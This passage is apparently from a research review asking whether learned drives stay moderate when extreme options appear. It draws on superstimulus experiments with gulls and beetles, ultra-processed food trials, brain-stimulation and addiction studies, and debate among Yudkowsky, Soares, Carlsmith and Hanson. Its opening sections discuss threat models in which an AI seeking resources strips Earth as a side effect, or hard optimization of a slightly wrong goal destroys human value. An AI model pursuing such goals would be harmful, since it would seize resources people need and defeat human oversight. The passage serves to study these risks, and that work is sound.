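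Yudkowsky and Soares describe both the lazy servant and the sum of preferences as simplifications of a reason that is harder to convey. In their view, planning that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little, avoids pushing too much, and never builds anything else that pushes harder. Developers could penalize an AI for overdoing its tasks, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be a superficial fix that would fail by the time the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. They also doubt that companies would try, since lazy products make less money.

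The prediction rests on what its proponents see as a recurring lesson of past research. Human beings fit it poorly, since many stay easy-going for a lifetime while running quite complicated affairs. But nobody has repeatedly retrained those people to be more effective, and they can't rewrite their own minds, so their steadiness is little evidence of whether the trait would survive either.

### Chimpanzees, chickens and pets

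Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and work to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the cause is people wanting land and wood, not hatred of chimpanzees. Enough people care more about land and wood than about chimpanzees that the habitat disappears as a side effect. People who already have plenty of land can keep it and take the forest as well. An AI that wanted resources could likewise use the Earth and everything beyond it. It would have to give up only a little to leave people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

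They think a satiable AI could be deadly in the same incidental way. It might be content with a few solar systems, but it would start on Earth, and the most direct way to get them could involve stripping the planet until nobody could live there.

The treatment of farm animals fits this pattern better than the treatment of chimpanzees. According to United Nations food statistics, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. That is about ten for every person alive. Few people who eat chickens wish them harm. They want cheap meat, and the birds' lives count for little in its price. Shoppers and farmers with ordinary human values produced this outcome, which resembles what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved about attributes that a score leaves out.

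There are counterexamples, which show that human concern can extend to much weaker creatures with no bargaining power. People lavish money and affection on pets. Governments have given roughly a sixth of the world's land some form of official protection, at least on paper. Vegans give up food that most people enjoy for the sake of animals, so in their case a learned moral view overrides an old and strong appetite.

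None of these cases is very reassuring about scale. Surveys in rich countries seldom find that more than a few per cent of people are vegan, and everyone else's shopping largely determines how many chickens farmers raise. A reader's comment under the forum copy of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who observes that dogs are friendly because breeders ruthlessly selected against aggression. Boudry argues that AI systems are similarly domesticated, since their makers also select for friendliness. His point is hopeful while people do the selecting. It would be less hopeful if people became the pets, because their owner would decide which human traits to keep, and most of the 80 billion slaughtered animals belong to domesticated species too.

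Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson first published his reply to the book, disagreed about why people conserve nature. One argued that people in rich countries cherish nature once they no longer have to struggle to survive, and cited the retreat from exploitation since the environmental movement of the 1970s. Another replied that people exploited nature as long as they could move on to another patch, and began to preserve it when they ran out. If the first reader is right, comfort lets people's concern for other species show, but if the second is right, people preserve nature because it has become scarce, and a mind with a whole galaxy to expand into would not face that scarcity. Both explanations predict national parks in rich, crowded countries, so the parks aren't evidence for one over the other.

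### Whether human values would ruin one another

Yudkowsky argues that hard optimization for a slightly wrong goal tends to destroy what people care about. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why this should be true only of machines. If two goals agree only over familiar options, a much wider search may find an outcome that is best by one goal but no better than a random arrangement of matter by the other. This reasoning, which alignment researchers call extremal Goodhart, is the same whether the goals belong to an AI or to another person.

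Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include one perfect experience repeated endlessly, and people living in machines that give them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith has friends whose ethics would permit both. He imagines people who want as much pleasure as possible splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of what the best pleasure is. Each faction's paradise would be worthless to the others. He also mentions plain egoists, since Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

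One answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but never its values, so the values of an AI that reflects on what it wants can drift almost anywhere. Carlsmith replies that people also have a messy collection of drives, which they tidy up as they think, with nothing outside them to correct the result. He adds that if people's selfish wants would eventually saturate and leave room for kinder ones, developers might be able to make an AI's wants saturate too.

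Carlsmith thinks people are less dangerous to one another than this suggests. He expects that a great many of them would produce a far better future than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. He is most frightened by the idea of any single agent with total power and a perfectly consistent goal. He says human coexistence has involved "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do in that position. Human moderation therefore comes partly from the balance of power, as the worrying reading holds. But if his optimism about people is justified, small differences in values are sometimes harmless even when someone optimizes hard, and it would be useful to know which differences those are.

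One commenter in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a page of replies to the essay, answers that one person's values can contain a pointer to another's. If Alice cares even slightly that Bob gets whatever he wants, her search for the best outcome takes his odd tastes into account, even if she doesn't share them. Another commenter imagines a population in which everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if the others starve. Any of them would make a terrible dictator, but they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone, because each wants only a limited amount. If each wanted all the food there was, no machine could satisfy them all.

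Hanson applies the same doubt to the future in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. As he reads the book, nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He objects that the same argument applies to any descendants changed by selection or training. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", it implies that we must prevent "them" from existing, even if they are our great-grandchildren. When some people replied that AI would change faster, he answered that culture also changes values fairly quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the pace of events the creatures experience.

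In the comments, someone Hanson took to be one of the book's authors compared values to an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will wreck an engine, the commenter said, but a knowledgeable engineer's changes may not, and people who love fun can likewise deliberately raise others who love fun. Hanson asked whether such knowledgeable changes are any easier to make in human descendants than in AI. Another reader objected that the book denies only that anyone can reliably predict the details of what a mind will want. Hanson replied that if the broad features are predictable, developers can build AIs with broad features that they like.

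His reply is strong if liking the broad features is enough, but extremal Goodhart puts that in doubt. The engine comparison also has a weakness, because nobody engineered most of the changes in human values so far. Every generation grows old among younger people who are stronger and want somewhat different things, and the young mostly look after the old. But the young learned many of their values from the parents they now care for, and values usually change only a little in thirty years.

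## Experiments with exaggerated stimuli, from bird eggs to engineered food

Animals and people may look moderate only because extreme options are missing, and researchers can test this by supplying one. Biologists have done so with birds and insects since the 1930s, using plaster eggs and cardboard heads. More recently, nutrition researchers have run trials that raise the same question about packaged food.

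In biology, a superstimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue that triggers a drive more strongly than the natural cue does. It works only under three conditions. The drive must respond to a cue, such as sweetness, and not to what the cue signals, such as calories. The response must keep rising beyond the range of natural cues. And someone must be able to make a cue beyond that range.

The second condition follows from how drives form. If larger eggs tend to hatch healthier chicks, a bird that prefers the larger of two eggs will leave more offspring. If no nest ever contains an egg the size of a football, a preference that extends to eggs that large does the bird no harm, so natural selection does not correct it.

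### Peak shift

Learning within a lifetime can overshoot as well. Suppose a trainer gives an animal food for choosing a circle 10 cm wide and nothing for choosing one 8 cm wide. In a model that the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, the animal learns a tendency to approach, strongest at 10 cm, and a tendency to avoid, strongest at 8 cm. Both extend to similar sizes and weaken with distance from their peaks. If approach peaks at 100, avoidance peaks at 60, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, then subtracting avoidance from approach gives the strongest net attraction at about 10.7 cm, a larger circle than the one that earned food.

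| Circle width | Approach | Avoidance | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 9 cm | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 10 cm | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 11 cm | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 12 cm | 61 | 8 | 53 |

An animal that earns food by choosing one circle but not a slightly smaller one should come to prefer an even larger circle, though it has never earned food from that size. Psychologists call this peak shift. H. M. Hanson demonstrated it in 1959 with pigeons that earned food by pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of a slightly longer wavelength. They later pecked most at about 540, shifted away from the unrewarded wavelength. Pigeons trained with only the 550 light pecked most at 550.

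The overshoot has a limit, though. In the example, the net pull drops to 13 for a 14 cm circle because the approach tendency is weaker at that size. A preference learned this way shifts a step past the trained size, but not all the way to the largest circle available.

### Gulls, butterflies and beetles

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen, the Dutch biologist who coined the term "supernormal stimulus", and A. C. Perdeck reported experiments in which they showed chicks models and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip than at a parent's bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod matched what a crouching hatchling sees from below. Later tests gave that idea little support and produced some evidence that the rod resembles the food chicks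 choose.

The evidence on the spot's colour was weaker than textbooks suggested. In Tinbergen's first counts, from the 1940s, black spots drew more pecks than red ones. He had shown the red-spotted head more often than the others, so the chicks may have grown used to it, but his later accounts presented a cleaner result. Machteld (2013) reproduces a summary by the biologist Carel ten Cate, who traced how successive publications drifted from the original data. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the study. Chicks again preferred black under the original design, but they preferred red when every colour appeared equally often, according to a news report reposted in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. Tinbergen's hunch was therefore right, although his first data didn't support it. This correction to the colour findings doesn't affect the result with the banded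 rod.

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, studied which features of an egg matter to a gull. He and his students took about 200 dummy eggs, including giant and square ones, to a colony on the island of Terschelling. In tests, he and Jaap Kruijt put two dummies on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. Gulls favoured dummies larger than any egg a gull lays. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, shape and size mattered most, while colour and dots mattered little.

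Males of the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly, chase the flicker of a female's wings. In the 1950s, Dietrich Magnus replaced the female with a striped rotating cylinder and found that faster flicker attracted males more strongly. This held far beyond the rate of real wings, up to roughly the speed at which the butterfly's eye can no longer separate the flashes, so the limit came from the males' eyesight and not from a preference for the natural rate. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, dimpled glass resembles a very large female. The beetles stayed on the bottles until someone removed them, and one stayed even while ants attacked it.

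These drives are evolved, so they are mainly relevant to comparing AI training with natural selection. Peak shift is learned, and its overshoot is milder. Experience can also make a drive more exact. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman counted pecks in the same way with another species. He later found that week-old chicks were much better than hatchlings at telling a realistic head from a crude one.

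### Feeding trials

Unlike beetles that try to mate with beer bottles, people can reason about what attracts them, including food. The best-known test of how people respond to engineered food is a 2019 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food (industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives) and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. The researchers matched the food on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

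*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that people ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, almost all of them from carbohydrate and fat. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks and lost the same amount on the other diet. For an adult who needs 2,000 to 2,500 calories a day, the extra calories are an excess of a fifth to a quarter, which is large enough to matter but far less extreme than the beetles' behaviour.

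| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Extra calories a day on ultra-processed food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, 2019 | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 |
| Japanese trial | 9 | 1 week | 814 |
| Dicken and colleagues, 2025 | 55 | 8 weeks | 327, self-reported |
| Preston, 2025 | 43 | 3 weeks | no significant difference |

The Japanese trial involved only nine overweight men, and *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, a review of this research, notes that the two diets also differed in fibre. The review also criticises Hall's trial for comparing ravioli with baked cod, which differ in much more than processing. Preston and colleagues supplied food to young men at home but did not objectively check what they ate, according to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*.

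The longest of the four trials best supports the reassuring reading. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) gave 55 English adults two diets that both followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. Most participants were women, and on average they already got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They lost weight on both diets, 2.06% on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, so ultra-processed food that met the guidelines didn't make them overeat. But the order of the diets affected the result, and only about two-thirds of the participants completed food diaries.

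If ultra-processed food were a superstimulus like the banded rod, people should want it more, but *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* notes that Hall's participants rated the two diets equally pleasant and familiar. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* defends a rival explanation, that people eat soft, calorie-dense food faster and so have taken in more by the time they feel full. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 41 people with two ultra-processed diets, one with textures that slow eating and one with textures that speed it up. People ate less on the slow diet over the two weeks, so processing alone can't be the explanation.

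A reanalysis of Hall's data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, points to the same conclusion. Participants offered unprocessed food picked out fruit and vegetables. Their lunches and dinners weighed 57% more than the ultra-processed ones but contained fewer calories, about 719 compared with 830.

On this account, people eat the extra calories because fullness does less to stop them. Moderate eaters start a meal because they are hungry and stop because they are full, much as the teacher with two habits stopped adding drill when her class grew restless. When people can eat a food faster than fullness sets in, fullness no longer stops them in time, while hunger is as strong as before. This is less dramatic than a drive that rises without limit, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on many partial checks, because an ordinary change of texture weakened one of them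 even though people rated the food no tastier.

### Candy bars, ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky applied the idea to consumer goods in 2007, in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. A candy bar, he wrote, holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. Firms have a reason to make their products ever more addictive, since one that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. They have no equally strong incentive to make products healthy, because nobody can taste healthiness. Yudkowsky was especially worried about video games, having read of players who died after days without rest. He thought people had a limited supply of willpower, suited to the temptations their ancestors faced, which could run out. But when 23 laboratories tested in 2016 whether self-control runs down with use, they found an effect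 close to zero.

His 2025 book with Soares uses the food example to argue that evolved preferences are hard to predict. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online material, explains that it was far easier for natural selection to connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward than to give an animal the concept of nutrition. In the book, aliens who know this about human ancestors predict that people will love raw bear fat with honey and salt. People instead buy ice cream, and some go out of their way to eat sucralose, which is sweet but supplies none of the useful energy for which a taste for sugar was selected. Malmesbury's *There is way too much serendipity* (2024) puts the artificial sweetener industry's revenue at $30 billion a year.

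Bear fat entered the argument because the older version wrongly treated ice cream as more extreme than the foods available to our ancestors. Honey is about 82% sugar and animal fat is nearly all fat, so an equal mixture is 41% sugar and 50% fat, while ice cream is typically around 20% sugar and 10% fat. A hunter with access to honey could have mixed three parts of it with seven parts fat and exceeded ice cream in sugar, fat and salt. When a critic pointed this out, Yudkowsky conceded and argued instead that people ended up preferring a food whose appeal depends on details, such as being frozen, that nobody could easily have predicted.

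His concession matters because it changes what the example shows. The original example was a cue pushed past everything in the ancestral range, while the repaired one is about unpredictability, and an outcome can be hard to predict without being extreme. When researchers looked for the ice cream people like best, they found one with about 15% sugar and 15% fat, well short of the maximum of either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the comparison with ice cream is an analogy with no evidence behind it.

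Sucralose is harder to explain away, because it satisfies the desire for sweetness without providing the calories that desire once tracked. Drinking it looks less strange from the drinker's side, since most people who choose a diet drink want sweetness and also want to avoid gaining weight, and the drink serves both values.

### The bear fat tasting

In November 2025 a blogger at Inkhaven, a writing residency in Berkeley, tested the aliens' recipe. He used rendered bear fat to avoid the parasites that raw fat might carry, and served it with honey and flaky salt on bread and crackers. About ten people came, and six of them rated both the snack and ice cream out of 10.

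| Taster | Bear fat, honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

The two averages are identical, at 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one had no preference. Six people are too few to prove much, and these six knew what the tasting was about. They compared a bite of something made with expensive ingredients to their memory of ice cream. Several commenters doubted that anyone could eat a bowl of the bear fat without feeling ill. Yudkowsky suspected that some of his readers were keen to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody was selling it if a third of tasters liked it better than ice cream.

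Commenters replied that bears are dangerous, slow to breed and expensive to feed, while a cow turns grass into cream for years without being killed. An alien who considered farming could therefore easily have predicted dairy fat and plant sugar. One commenter argued that if people like the bear fat as much as ice cream and eat less of it only because it is harder to supply, they should move towards the aliens' prediction as they become richer and more capable. The analogy supports the argument about AI only if the opposite happens, and a mind drifts away from what its training suggests as its options widen.

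Such predictions are easier in hindsight. Another commenter asked whether anybody could make a comparable prediction about an evolved trait they didn't already know about, and nobody did. Someone who knew how human taste evolved could have predicted that people would want sweet, salty and fatty food, but frozen cream on a cone would have been much harder to predict. Falk Lieder's view that the taste was predictable seems right about the general preference. Whether that is enough depends on how much the details matter, and for dessert they hardly do.

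### Who looks for the strongest stimulus

Barrett observes in *Supernormal Stimuli* that animals encounter exaggerated stimuli, such as giant eggs for gulls, mostly when experimenters build them, whereas people build their own. But the people who build them are often not the people who respond to them. A food company searches for a strong stimulus by trying out recipes and keeping what sells, while the shopper picks something familiar from a shelf, with no plan to find whatever would activate her taste buds most. Turner distinguishes having a value from searching for what triggers it, and the shopper only has the value.

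It doesn't protect her much. People in Britain get more than half of their calories from ultra-processed food, as Dicken and colleagues report, and nearly two-thirds of British adults are overweight or obese. The worrying interpretation requires only a competent designer who can target the drive. A mind that could design its own stimuli wouldn't need a company to do it, although it would still need a reason to target its own drives.

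Sugar and butter are cheap, and people have long been able to mix them in any proportion, yet they dilute their syrup and seldom eat sweetened butter from a bowl. This shows that liking peaks at a moderate amount of sugar, but not that people hold back from what they like most, since someone who wanted the greatest possible pleasure would dilute the syrup too. Better evidence for restraint is that most adults know their favourite food, can afford it, and don't have it at every meal. One commenter on the bear fat tasting described gorging on sweets while trying to lose weight, feeling dreadful, and finding afterwards that the experience had changed what he wanted, so that frosting disgusted him. Other people deliberately try to reduce an appetite, and some take medicines to do it.

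*The age of superstimuli*, a 2018 blog post that takes the pessimistic view, names self-control and regulation as the only restraints left, but it omits boredom. Psychologists have shown that a particular food becomes less pleasant as a person eats it, while other foods keep their appeal. This alone stops most people from finishing a second tub of ice cream. Food designers can get around it by offering variety. When Barbara Rolls and colleagues served people a four-course meal in 1984, those who got a different food at each course ate about 60% more calories than those who got the same food four times.

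## Addiction studies: how many people a strong reward captures

Fullness and boredom limit how strongly food can drive a person's behavior. Electrodes and drugs act more directly on the brain's reward circuits, so they are a harder test of restraint. Turner's argument from human kindness relied on most adults not devoting themselves to stimulating those circuits. Most adults have never had a brain electrode or tried heroin, so the useful evidence comes from people who have.

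### Electrodes

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received a pulse of current deep in its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the experimenters then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked persistently to do so. Olds and Peter Milner published the finding in 1954. One of their rats pressed a lever for the current more than 7,000 times in 12 hours.

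In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, while rats with electrodes in the septum kept eating.

The one-hour limit mattered, because rats kept eating and sleeping when Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave them food and current around the clock. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, gave rats a direct choice and found that they either clearly preferred sugar pellets to brain stimulation or had no preference. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea that stimulation outweighs the need to eat, because rats that received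 it continuously for up to six weeks lost weight only at first. But the experimenters delivered that current, so the rats never had to give up a meal to get it.

The few human cases all involve patients. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a young man who pressed a button to stimulate his brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when staff took it away. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with a brain electrode implanted for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

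### Wanting without liking

The woman's behaviour makes more sense if the pull towards a reward and the pleasure of getting it are separate. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) calls these wanting and liking, and describes the experiments that separated them. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats never again sought food or any other reward, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, still rate milkshakes as highly as other people do.

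Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction combines this with findings that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to drugs and drug cues, and that the change lasts for months or years. If dopamine produces wanting, then wanting should grow with use while liking stays the same or shrinks. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between two buttons, one of which delivered a dose of cocaine so low that they believed it was a placebo. They insisted that they were sampling both buttons equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

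An older theory, that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal, has trouble explaining why they relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Another theory treats addiction as habit, but addicted people have to solve new problems every day to find money and a seller. They use their intelligence to serve the drive, which counts against the idea that intelligence restrains it.

Unlike a superstimulus, sensitization strengthens the response to an ordinary cue. If a person's values compete for control of what they do, as Turner and Pope suggest, a drug gives one of them more influence without giving the person any better reason to act on it. Many addicted people sincerely want to quit, so the drive that has become extreme is one they don't endorse.

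### How many people become dependent, and how many stop

Surveys usually count someone as dependent if they show at least three of seven signs within a year, such as tolerance, withdrawal, or failed attempts to stop. The standard American estimates come from a national survey that interviewed 43,093 adults in 2001–2002 and re-interviewed 34,653 of them about three years later. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used it in 2011 to estimate how many users ever become dependent. The reference site Drug Policy Facts reproduces their figures. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (Cougle, Hakes and colleagues, 2016) used the same survey to study people who took a drug at least weekly.

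| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life | Dependent, among weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 15.6% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 49.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 25.0% |

The last column counts people who were dependent at the first interview or became dependent by the second. The cocaine figure covers only the first interview and only 58 users. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. They also report that under 4% of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use.

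These people chose to try the drug, so the rates may not apply to people who never tried it. The survey is also more than twenty years old. In more recent federal surveys, about one in six Americans aged 12 or over had an alcohol or drug use disorder in the past year, although that count includes mild cases and excludes nicotine.

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually recover. *Quitting Drugs* (Heyman, 2013) analysed national surveys and found that a roughly constant proportion of those still dependent recovered each year. Half of the people dependent on cocaine had recovered after four years, and half of those dependent on alcohol had recovered after 16 years. At those rates, about 3% of the cocaine group would still be dependent after 20 years, compared with 42% of the alcohol group. Heyman reports that about 5% of dependent cocaine users remained heavy users well into their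 forties.

The main objection is that household surveys miss the worst cases. *Recovery from a Drug or Alcohol Use Problem* (2025), from the US health agency SAMHSA, reports that in 2022–2024, 72.8% of American adults who had ever had a drug or alcohol problem considered themselves recovered or in recovery. The survey excluded people in jail and homeless people outside shelters.

Studies that follow patients are less encouraging. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports that in an Australian group, the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18–20 years. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 11 years, but it would have continued if people had kept quitting at a constant rate. Studies of this kind also over-represent people whose addiction was severe enough to need treatment. The true rate of recovery probably lies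 between these results and the more optimistic ones, with a majority who stop and a minority who may never do so.

The sociologist Lee Robins found that 45% of US soldiers had used opium or heroin in Vietnam, and about a fifth said they had become addicted there, according to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that only 5% of the addicted soldiers remained addicted in their first year home.

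This is often cited as evidence that people can simply choose to stop. It also supports the worrying reading, because many of these men would never have become addicted if the army hadn't sent them somewhere with cheap, pure heroin. Their moderation before and after the war depended partly on where they were.

### Sweet water, company and cash

Offering animals an alternative tests whether a strong reward has left them unable to value anything else. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between an intravenous dose of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats first sampled both. By the end, 94% preferred the sweet water.

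Raising the dose sixfold, to half of what would cause convulsions, didn't change this. Nor did three weeks of access to cocaine for six hours a day, during which the rats' intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is a superstimulus. However, their rats liked a 4% sugar solution, which is weaker than orange juice, just as much. A simpler explanation is that most rats don't find cocaine very attractive when something pleasant is available.

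A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how much more work rats would do for sweet water than for cocaine, requiring up to 16 times as much. Even among the rats with the heaviest past cocaine use, fewer than 15% kept choosing cocaine when they were hungry and could have sugar. That share is close to the roughly one-fifth of human users who become dependent, although the two figures measure different things.

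Company can draw rats away from drugs as well as sugar can. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes a 2018 procedure in which Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues gave rats a choice between a drug injection and a door that opened onto another rat. *What does a dollar mean to you?* reports that in a later version with cocaine, every rat chose company every time, unless the experimenters delayed the meeting or punished the rat for choosing it. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* adds that rats will work to switch on the neurons that company activates, so drugs and company may compete within the same brain system.

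The best-known experiment on this subject is less reliable. In the late 1970s Bruce Alexander and colleagues in Canada built Rat Park, a large enclosure where rats lived together. These rats drank much less morphine solution than rats in isolated cages. In 1996 Bruce Petrie found no such effect, and suggested that the strain of rat might have changed. Other attempts gave mixed results. The original groups were small, and the researchers measured drinking differently in the cages and the park. The general idea has better support than the experiment. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, which reviews newer work, concludes that isolation and social defeat generally increase drug-taking, while rewarding company can protect against it.

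Treatments that pay people to abstain apply the same idea. In 1991 Stephen Higgins and colleagues combined incentives for staying off cocaine with education about the drug and its consequences, and their patients stayed abstinent significantly longer than patients in a 12-step programme. Reviews disagree about how much of the benefit lasts once payments end. But if modest rewards can outweigh the pull of a drug, that pull does not override everything else a person values.

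### Gambling and phones

The proportions look similar for gambling, which involves no drug. In 2024 Louisa Degenhardt's group pooled surveys from 68 countries and territories and estimated that about 1.4% of adults had a gambling problem. Among people who played online casino or slot games, the figure was about 16%. Part of the gap may arise because people with gambling problems seek out those games.

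Phone apps allow a finer measurement, because researchers can track people's use and let them choose to reduce it. In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media and similar apps. Their use fell, and stayed somewhat lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that it was partly habit. Others got a tool for setting their own daily limits and cut their use by 16% without being paid to.

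From these results the economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model of how people choose, but it implies that people endorse the other 69% of the time they spend on these apps, which is a more ordinary kind of capture than addiction.

### Guarding against one's own drives

The users who set limits were protecting one set of wants from another. Economists call such limits commitment devices. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference was still there after a year. Another commitment device is GAMSTOP, a service that blocks people in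 Britain from licensed gambling websites. More than half a million people have registered with it.

Demand for appetite-reducing medicines is much larger. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of American adults who had ever taken a semaglutide-type drug rose from 12% in May 2024 to 18% in November 2025. Some take them for diabetes, but many pay for them to reduce their appetite. In a nine-week trial of 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues found that low doses of semaglutide reduced craving and the amount people drank on drinking days, but not the number of drinking days. Smokers in the trial also cut down on cigarettes.

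Turner expects reflective agents to protect their values. People's use of medicine that reduces appetite shows that they do, but late and with difficulty keeping it up. Millions of people have taken this medicine, which is a crude way to weaken one of their strongest drives. They mostly did so after their appetite had already harmed them, and many stop taking it, after which the weight tends to return.

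### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a more complete temptation, a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as a sign that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

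In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of respondents refused to enter the machine. But they may have refused because they preferred to keep the life they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students whether they would want to leave if they learned that they were already in the machine. 46% chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and 87% chose to stay when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had already spent half his time in the machine, and only 55% thought he should choose reality.

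So the 84% overstates how much people value reality for its own sake. A bias towards the current situation would protect people from a new temptation, but would also help keep them in one that had already captured them. But Nozick's machine offers a varied life with friends and achievements, so choosing it is different from choosing endless pleasure. Some respondents to the questionnaire may also doubt that the machine would work. How people respond to heroin deserves more weight, because that offer is real.

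### Who gets captured

The share of people who behave as the worrying reading predicts depends on the reward and on how long they must stay dependent to count. About one in five people who try alcohol or cocaine become dependent at some point, as do about two in three who try nicotine. Fewer stay dependent for long. If Heyman's recovery rates apply to Lopez-Quintero's users, about one in 150 people who try cocaine would still be dependent 20 years after their dependence began, compared with about one in ten who try alcohol.

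Dependence on alcohol lasts longer than dependence on illegal drugs, which is a problem for the reassuring reading that learned values resist being pushed to extremes. Alcohol is cheap and legal, so dependent drinkers may have less reason to quit, since they are seldom arrested for using it. If so, part of what restrains drug use is people's circumstances.

Biology accounts for some of the difference between people. Robinson and Berridge include genes, sex and past stress among the factors that affect how easily the dopamine system becomes sensitized. Social circumstances also matter. In Cougle and colleagues' data, weekly drinkers who were married or living with a partner had less than a third the odds of dependence of other weekly drinkers, though part of that link may exist because dependence can end marriages. Their follow-up interviews give better evidence about causes. Weekly drinkers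 who were depressed but not yet dependent at the first interview had 1.4 times the odds of becoming dependent by the second, compared with those who were not depressed.

Among weekly drinkers, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 12% lower odds of dependence, and the pattern for cannabis was similar. Among weekly smokers, schooling was almost unrelated to dependence. If ability made people better at pursuing a drive to its extreme, educated users might instead become dependent more often.

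## Birth records: what evolved drives do in affluent societies

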